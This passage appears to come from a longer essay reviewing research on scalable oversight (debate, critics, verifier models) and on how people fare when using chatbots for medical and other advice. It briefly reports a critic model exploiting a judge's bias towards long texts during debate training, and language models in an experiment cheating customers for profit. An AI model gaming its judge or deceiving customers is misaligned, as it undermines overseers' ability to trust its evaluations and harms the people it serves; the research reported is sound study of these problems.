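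In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. This should help the judge if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

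| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Model judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was. A user with one chatbot is much like the judge with one adviser, except that chatbots are not normally assigned a wrong answer to defend. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it.

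Part of the benefit of debate in Khan and colleagues' study came from hiding the story from the judges, since the debaters supplied evidence the judges lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, where the judges could see everything. Judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser defending a randomly assigned answer, but on these added tasks they did not consistently do better than when they answered the question themselves.

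*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more precise idea of when debate works. One model proposes a solution, a copy of it acts as critic, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, because a critic that is no better than the judge at assessing solutions has little to add. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

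In the newest study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, and made sure that about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than chance and is well below Khan and colleagues' 88%. These judges had no tool to mark genuine quotations, which may explain much of the difference.

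Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the more confident, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Among model judges with no assigned starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of identical models were more likely to talk a correct minority out of its answer than to correct a mistaken one.

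Debate can also be part of training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues added a critic to the mathematics experiment in which the judge had grown steadily less reliable. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the real answers reached 77.3%. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which exploited the judge's bias towards long texts. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they concede that some good objections need more. They think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers impose some restriction like this.

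### Verifier models

Another approach is to get finer judgements from the same judge. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) note that when agents attempt command-line tasks many times, at least one attempt is usually correct. Across all the attempts on one leaderboard, this was true of 98.9% of the tasks, but the correct attempt is difficult to identify. An ordinary model judge gives each attempt a whole-number mark, and in their tests 27% of comparisons ended in a tie.

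The verifier averages all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judging model assigns to each. If the model gives a 60% chance to a mark of 14 and a 40% chance to 15, the attempt gets 14.4 instead of 14. The verifier also repeats the evaluation and combines scores for separate criteria. In one example, two attempts both made a slow database query faster, but only one included a check on the real database that the results were still the same. The judging model's evaluation described this difference in hedged terms, which a single whole-number mark could easily lose.

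Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the verifier, rated a successful attempt above a failed one in 73.1% of comparisons with one possible mark and 77.5% with 20. Combining three criteria raised this to 78.3%, compared with 75% to 76% for any one of them. Some of the attempts came from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, so the method can help a weaker judge. The verifier still rated the failed attempt higher, or the two equally, in more than a fifth of comparisons. Repeating the evaluation can't catch a flaw that the verifier misses every time.

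## Models that do well alone and badly with users

A benchmark question normally includes all the information the model needs, and nobody has to act on the reply. A tenant who asks a model about a lease has to decide which facts to mention and then what to take from the answer. Premise 7 of the argument from score to use is that the model's ability is not lost at either step. The most thorough test of this premise comes from medicine.

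### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses people might notice at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right for the patient. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key. The scenarios also included irrelevant details that participants had to filter out.

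Participants imagined that they were the patient. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Their list of conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the answer key.

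Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better than the chatbot users, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%.

The models were much weaker at choosing what to do. They chose correctly in 56.3% of cases when working alone. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

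The result for conditions is an evaluation paradox. People who can consult an adviser that is nearly always right will plausibly end up at least as well informed as people with a search engine, provided they tell the adviser what it needs to know and recognise the right answer when they hear it.

### Where the right answer got lost

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | A relevant condition came up in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
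|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

The first loss occurred because users gave the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a participant who complained of severe stomach pains but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. The test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues could not reveal such omissions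 because clinicians wrote all of its cases.

The second loss came after the model had replied. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most about 34.5% of final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Relevant conditions came up most often in conversations with Command R+, but its users named the fewest of them.

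The models made mistakes too. Two of them focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia", where the patient had been. In another conversation, a model recommended both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain. Two others started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more details.

Two participants given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. The model suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room and a painkiller. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light so strong they couldn't stand it, and asked what to do. The model advised going to the emergency room.

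Bean told the reporter that "very, very small words make very big differences", but one of those words, "suddenly", carries medical information, and the model mentioned it in its second reply. The first participant had left out an important symptom. Even so, the model should at least have asked how the headache began, because it was severe and came with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. A doctor would have asked, so the patient would not have needed to know that it mattered.

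### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams, such as those in the MedQA benchmark. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60% needed to pass, but their scores were only weakly related to how well people did when they used the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

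The writer of an exam question has already selected the relevant findings and described them clearly, which a real patient would have to do. The question also ends when the model picks an answer. Exams therefore don't test either of the steps where the participants went wrong. The weak correlation is slightly less informative than it seems, because some conditions had very few questions. Only six concerned tinnitus, so a single question changed that score by 17 points, and scores that noisy would not predict much.

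Simulated patients showed that accuracy drops in conversation but greatly underestimated the drop, although having to hold a conversation should have made them a better test. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge, consult each of the three models and answer the same two questions as the participants. In 300 of these conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time.

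Simulated patients were a poor guide to which cases would cause trouble for real users. If simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real users did so only about 2 to 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients either always chose the right action or always chose a wrong one. One model following one prompt probably describes a case in much the same way every time, whereas people leave out different things. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately withheld a symptom to test the model's suggestions. A simulated patient may also be better at picking out the right suggestion because it still has the medical knowledge it was told not to use.

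The problem also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from the general knowledge benchmark MMLU into conversations between people and two models. The models' accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people would be with their help, including in mathematics and physics.

### Old models and imaginary patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the model in the study and that its newer ones were much better at answering health questions. It also said that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. This should reduce the first loss, but the trial's own figures suggest that it would not be enough. As a rough model,

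share of users who name a relevant condition = share of conversations in which one comes up × share of those users who keep it

In the trial this was at most 0.69 × 0.5, or about 34%. If the models had always had complete information, the first factor would have risen to about 0.95, and the result to about 47%, roughly level with the control group. If users had instead kept every relevant suggestion they received, the result would have been 69% without any better questions. (The calculation ignores people who thought of a condition themselves, and better conversations might also make the right suggestion easier to recognise.)

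The participants were also not ill. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the study, pointed out that people may use chatbots differently when the symptoms are their own. Someone with a real stomach ache can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to continue the conversation than a participant paid £2.25. The control group also worked from imaginary cases for the same pay, so these differences can't easily explain why it did better, but they could still exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the models with users.

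The scoring may also exaggerate that gap because it doesn't penalize wrong conditions. A model that lists several possibilities is more likely to include a match than a participant who names one or two. This affects comparisons between the groups of participants less, because they all answered the same question.

The trial found that people who didn't use chatbots were better at naming conditions. It found no reliable difference in how well people decided whether to go to hospital, which probably matters more to most patients. Bean and colleagues therefore go too far when they say on the project's web page that people are better off not using chatbots.

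Another trial suggests that giving a model complete information is not enough to make its advice useful. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, had 600 people in Germany choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then read advice and choose again. The researchers had already entered the full case descriptions, which came from real patients, so users could not leave anything out. The share of correct decisions barely changed with ChatGPT's advice, from 54.8% to 54.2%. Advice from Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%.

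Most of Ada's benefit came from mild cases. People correctly chose self-care in 36.9% of these cases after using Ada, up from 13.1%, and in 8.1% after using ChatGPT, down from 16.3%. Most people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice chose more urgent care. Models may also have less room to improve people's choice of care than their diagnoses. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, found that models alone chose the right level of care 58% to 76% of the time and laypeople 47% to 62%.

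Kopka and colleagues ran their trial in March 2024, so it can't show how newer models would do. The closest evidence on those is a Google study by Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. It included 802 American adults who were preparing for real medical appointments between November 2025 and May 2026. All of them talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some used an ordinary chatbot version with minimal instructions, while the others used a version that followed a set sequence, first asking about their situation and ending with questions for the doctor and a summary.

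Clinicians who did not know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the ordinary ones. After the structured version, 73.8% of patients felt prepared, compared with 57.0% after the ordinary one. Both groups used the same model, so any benchmark score for it would have been identical. The way a chatbot conducts a conversation can evidently make a substantial difference to its users.

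But the trial had no group without AI, and it didn't measure whether anybody reached a correct diagnosis. The clinicians reviewed only completed conversations, and about four in ten were never completed. Patients' ratings of how well prepared they felt did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial by Bean and colleagues with the models of 2026, so we don't know whether its main result still holds.

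Real patients also use chatbots over a longer period than any of these trials allowed. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks. The patients used chatbots to prepare for appointments, make sense of medical terms afterwards and get emotional support. The study did not measure accuracy, but it suggests that naming a condition from a single conversation is only a small part of what patients want from a chatbot.

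### Medical students who beat the model

A smaller trial had the opposite result with the same model, GPT-4o. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 German students three cases of rheumatic disease. Students with ChatGPT put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 71.6% for the model alone and 32.4% for students who had only websites and other ordinary sources.

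The individual cases only partly support the obvious explanation, that medical students know some medicine. In the first case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, none of the 34 students in the control group found the diagnosis, while 85.3% of those with ChatGPT did. Students accepted the right suggestion even though they could hardly have recognised the disease themselves.

In the second case, a 20-year-old woman had rheumatoid arthritis. Before using ChatGPT, 73.5% of the students in that group had the right diagnosis. The model got it right only 17.6% of the time and usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood form. Afterwards, 52.9% of the students were right. Two students kept their correct diagnosis after asking the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease, which takes some prior knowledge to ask.

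This case also explains why the students outscored the model overall. Across the three cases, the 34 students got 79 of 102 answers right and the model got 73. On the arthritis case, the students were right 18 times and the model 6 times. On the other two cases together, the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times. The students therefore beat the model overall only because it failed badly on a case that most of them had already solved, and its advice on that case did more harm than good.

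The two trials also differed in ways unrelated to what the users knew:

- Information: Roemer and colleagues made students enter the complete case, and had them try again if they left something out. Bean and colleagues let people write what they liked.
- Prompt: the students used a prepared prompt that asked for five diagnoses with probabilities and short explanations.
- Cases: all three were typical examples of their diseases from public teaching material, which the model may have seen in training.
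- Comparison: the students without ChatGPT had far more trouble with rare diseases than the British control group had with common ones, so there was more room for improvement.

The complete entry removes the first loss seen in the British trial, and the prepared prompt may have reduced the second. These two differences are probably at least as important as prior knowledge, but no trial has separated their effects from those of prior knowledge. An experiment could do this by giving laypeople the complete entry and the prepared prompt, and letting medical students chat freely. Roemer and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was small and that early participants may have told later ones about the cases.

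### Doctors who pass over the right answer

Prior knowledge doesn't guarantee that users will get the full benefit of a good model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult written cases and could list three diagnoses for each. Doctors without help included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

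The doctors' knowledge protected them from GPT-5's errors but didn't ensure that they recognised its correct answers. Of 69 correct answers followed by a wrong suggestion, only one became wrong. But in the 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, the doctor corrected only 85. A lack of information cannot explain this, since the suggestions were based on the same cases the doctors were reading.

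Other trials with doctors have had mixed results. Bentegeac and colleagues cite one in which access to a model made almost no difference to doctors' scores, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with or without it. In another, two ways of working with AI raised doctors' accuracy from 75% to 82% and 85%, while the AI alone reached 90%. In a third, doctors gained 27.5 points after a course on using AI.

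Experience does not have a consistent effect either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, accuracy rose from 42% to 69% for mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% for senior ones after they saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. These doctors answered the same cases twice, and the second look might have helped a little on its own. Knowledge seems to have two opposing effects, because experts can judge a suggestion better but need it less.

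*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with radiology cases, found that the format of the advice also made a large difference to doctors' accuracy. Neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses was clearly better than no advice. This is a reason to doubt that the list of five diagnoses made the difference for the German students.

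Clinical decisions that experts rate more highly may not make patients healthier. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a model in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. The model commented automatically as clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, wrote their notes. Experts more often judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when officers had the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients seen with the model and 2.0% of those seen without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, though the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

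With so few failures in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The officers also made limited use of the model's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it justified only 28.4% of the time.

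### When a person and a model do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of this meta-analysis, found similar values of 0.53 and −0.35. It was therefore normal for chatbot users in the British trial to do worse than the models alone, but unusual for them to do worse than the control group at naming conditions.

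Whether people and AI do better together depends largely on which is better at the task. The combination outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that show this difference clearly, because the same researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI in both. The table lists them with the trials of students and kidney doctors.

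| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Kidney cases, doctors | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Rheumatology cases, students | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in nearly all of the experiments, so this skill would matter a great deal. The students' results fit this explanation when their three cases are considered separately, although they seem to contradict it when combined. The students improved on the model only in the arthritis case, where they had been much better than the model to begin with.

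As models improve, they will outperform their users at more tasks, and this evidence suggests that users will then waste more of what the models can do. People could still do better with a model than alone, as the kidney doctors did. The pattern is an average over very different experiments, and it was less discouraging when people created something, such as a text or a picture, than when they chose between options.

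There are recent exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which extends the work of Chang and colleagues, people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, even on questions it could not solve by itself. The study attributes this to people's skill in drawing out information, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree. It also found that GPT-4o's large lead over Llama-3.1-8B shrank greatly when people worked with each model. This weakens the case for using benchmarks to choose between models, since a wide gap in scores may mean only a small gap for users.

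People might get better at working with a model through practice, or they might become careless. Most trials are too short or too simple to tell. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how users' behaviour changes over time. Practice teaches people little unless they find out which answers were wrong. A doctor may learn this from a later test result, but a tenant who gets bad advice about a lease may not find out for years.

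## Users who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one

Premise 8 of the argument from score to use is that the user notices failures. This is hard to reconcile with two other plausible claims, that people mostly ask a model about things they don't know and that telling a right answer from a wrong one takes some knowledge of the subject. If both are true, the people who most need an answer are the least able to judge it, and premise 8 is false for them.

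This paradox is especially clear in schools. In *Why a careless use of AI tools may contribute to an epistemological crisis*, Strasser wants pupils to learn to verify what a model tells them, but concedes that this takes expertise beginners lack. Beginners may still be able to verify some answers, because checking an answer sometimes takes much less knowledge than producing it.

### What it costs to check

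Suppose the tenant from earlier sections gives a model three jobs.

The first is a spreadsheet formula that adds up a year's rent when the rent rises partway through. Without understanding the formula, the tenant can test it in a minute by entering last year's figures and comparing the result with the 7,872 euros shown on the bank statements. One test won't reveal every error (the formula may fail when the rise comes in mid-month), but it will catch most of the large ones.

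Suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter demanding the return of a deposit, and the model writes one that cites a statute and a deadline. The tenant can see whether the names and dates are right and whether the tone is firm enough. But checking whether the statute says what the letter claims, and whether an exception applies, would take the tenant about as much reading as writing the letter would have.

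Finally, the tenant asks for a translation of a lease in a language they can't read. They can't tell whether the clause on repairs is translated correctly by comparing the two versions. Strasser uses a similar case, a contract with far-reaching consequences, and recommends asking someone who is proficient in the language.

How hard an answer is to check depends on the user as much as on the task. A housing lawyer could check the letter in a few minutes, and a bilingual neighbour could check the lease. The tenant can make only partial checks, and these can mislead because models are best at spelling, tone and layout. Even if the letter is flawless in every respect the tenant can judge, that is only weak evidence that it gets the law right.

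People check less when checking takes more effort. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, and they were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Explanations from the system don't reliably help. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce this over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking is comparatively easy for the spreadsheet, but not for the letter or the lease.

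### Credence goods

Customers of mechanics and doctors have long had trouble judging what they buy. After a car repair, the customer knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts credence goods with search goods such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, and experience goods such as wine, whose quality buyers discover by using them.

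*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), an earlier survey, describes how a dishonest expert can use this advantage to provide too little, provide too much, or charge for work nobody did. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Sellers in such markets gain little from quality that buyers can't recognise, and buyers who understand this pay less or stay away. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a market where customers can't assess the service before or after buying it, and finds that some fraud always persists. Dulleck and Kerschbamer are more hopeful about markets in which, among other conditions, customers can verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for doing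 too little.

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, apply this to competition between AI providers. Users can see a model's price and speed, but only a share λ of them can make sense of truthful evidence that it is reliable. If the reliability of the better model is worth v to a user and its slowness costs ℓ, the average advantage that users perceive is

λv − ℓ

Suppose a model's extra reliability is worth 10 euros a month, its slowness reduces its value by 3 euros, and a fifth of users understand the evidence. The reliable model is worth 7 euros more, before any difference in price, but to users it looks 1 euro worse on average (0.2 × 10 − 3). Zhang and colleagues show that both firms may then offer the unreliable model, even though everyone together would gain if one firm offered the reliable model. This theoretical result assumes that users who can't read the evidence give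 reliability no weight. But developers advertise lower error rates, so they must expect some buyers to care.

The comparison with mechanics fits in that a user may learn of an error too late or never, but it is weaker in other respects. A dishonest mechanic knows which repair the car needs and conceals it, whereas usually nobody at the developer knows that a particular answer is wrong. A subscription also costs the same whether the tenant gets a sound letter or a faulty one, so nothing corresponds to charging for an imaginary repair. Many outputs aren't credence goods, since a reader can judge a joke and a user can see when a program crashes. And because millions of people use the same model, one outsider's test can inform far more people than a test of one mechanic could.

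Some of the theory's odder results depend on pricing. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, finds that customers gain nothing from an expert when checking is either prohibitively expensive or free. When it is free, the expert can charge the full value of the service. An expert who sets a price for each treatment can do this, but a chatbot provider that charges a flat monthly fee can't.

### Learning whom to trust

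Even simple algorithms can be credence goods, meaning that users cannot verify their quality. Biermann, Horton and Walter found this for an algorithm that helped people with an estimate, in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*. According to a later version of the study, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), participants had 60 seconds to guess the number of dots in an image, which ranged from 942 to 3,084. They then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. The algorithm's estimate was far too low because it counted dots in three small areas near the edges, where there were fewer of them.

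Participants who saw exactly where the algorithm had counted followed its advice less, but their guesses were no better. Others learned the true number after each of the 16 rounds, and their guesses did improve. An explanation can make people suspicious of advice without showing how far off it is. People can see that by comparing the advice with the right answer, but users who cannot check the advice seldom get to see the right answer.

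Users also lose out when they distrust good systems. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, had people choose between doing a task themselves and delegating it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about the systems, participants delegated too little when few were bad and too much when many were, and they learned little over ten rounds. When they could see each system's accuracy, they mostly avoided the bad ones. But even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and so earned around 20% less than they could have.

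In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) put language models in the role of experts who could profit by cheating. Each customer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and an expert could sell a cheap treatment that solved only the small one. When experts weren't liable for the outcome, human customers were less willing to approach a model than would have been worthwhile for the market as a whole, judging by theory and experience with human experts. Under the same condition, models earned more than human experts at the customers' expense.

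These customers knew the expert might gain by deceiving them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease sees no such motive, which may be one reason studies of ordinary questions find too much trust rather than too little.

### The calibration gap

Researchers can often calculate how much probability a language model gave to the answer it chose, but users see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this probability with people's confidence in the answer. They showed 301 Americans questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

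To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers, and averaged the differences. If people were 90% confident in every answer from a model that was right 55% of the time, the calibration error would be 35 percentage points. The error was much larger for people's confidence in the models' answers than for the models' own confidence, a difference called the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

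There was a similar gap in discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (50% is guessing):

| Model | Model's own confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 59.2% |

People were thus only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were wrong, although the models' internal probabilities contained a fairly good warning.

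In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long GPT-3.5's explanations were and how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Some answers came with only a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling whether they were right. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase, a difference too small to matter. Readers seem to have taken the extra words as a sign of competence, and most didn't know enough to use them as evidence of whether the answer was right.

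Readers responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed, but readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could now suspect that an answer was wrong without knowing the right one. Noticing a failure is therefore less useful than premise 8 suggests, unless the user can ask someone else or postpone the decision.

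The models are old, and Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions the models were unsure about, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. People who give high ratings out of habit will be less overconfident about a model that is usually right. But better accuracy alone would not help them spot the remaining wrong answers.

Newer studies suggest that fluent writing hides errors from more careful readers too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had evaluators rate the answers of several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also tended to conflate qualities such as correctness, relevance and consistency. Plausible-looking citations helped to conceal errors. However, the study was small and did not compare the same answers with and without citations,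 so it can't show how much citations alone add to trust.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 participants who did programming tasks with an AI agent and had some means of checking its code. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, much as the developers in METR's first trial felt faster than they were. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it. Being able to read the code was evidently not enough, because a silent defect gave participants no reason to look in the right place.

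### When errors become rarer

Before that experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again after a model cited an article that didn't exist. The accuracy paradox is that a more accurate model can leave its users with more errors if its good performance makes them stop checking.

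The arithmetic is simple. If a model is wrong at rate e and the user catches a share c of the errors, the share of answers that are wrong and get through is

e × (1 − c)

If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and the user catches 80% of those errors, 2% of its answers are errors the user misses. If a better model gets only 3% wrong but the user catches just 20% of the errors, the user misses errors in 2.4% of its answers. So more errors can get through with a better model if people don't check it as well as they checked the old one.

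The paradox has limits. With the better model, a user who caught a third of the errors would do as well as before. A model with an error rate below 2% would beat the old arrangement even if nobody checked its answers. Users who cannot check catch no errors from either model, so a fall from 10% to 3% is an improvement for them. The risk is mainly to people who could check but stop doing so, and to anyone who relies on them. A tenant who stops paying a lawyer to read the model's letters faces the same risk.

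Checking less may also be sensible. Suppose a wrong answer costs 500 euros, and a check costs 20 euros of the user's time and catches 80% of errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, checking reduces the expected cost per answer from 50 euros to 30. If the error rate falls to 3%, the expected cost is 15 euros without checking and 23 with it, so checking is no longer worthwhile. More errors then get through than before (3% instead of 2%), but the user's expected cost falls from 30 euros to 15. This is an improvement only if the person who saves the 20 euros also bears the 500-euro loss. A doctor who stops checking saves their own time, but the patient bears much of the harm from an error.

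Dell'Acqua models this trade-off in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good, with the help of a signal from a machine. The recruiter can follow the signal without effort, or guarantee the right decision by making an effort C, measured as a share of the value of deciding correctly. The effort is worthwhile only when the signal leaves enough doubt, with the probability that the candidate is good lying between C and 1 − C. The table shows the results for C = 0.2 and equal numbers of good and bad candidates.

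| Machine alone wrong | Cases in which the recruiter just follows it | Recruiter with machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 12.5% | 74% | 3.7% |
| 3.1% | 94% | 1.2% |

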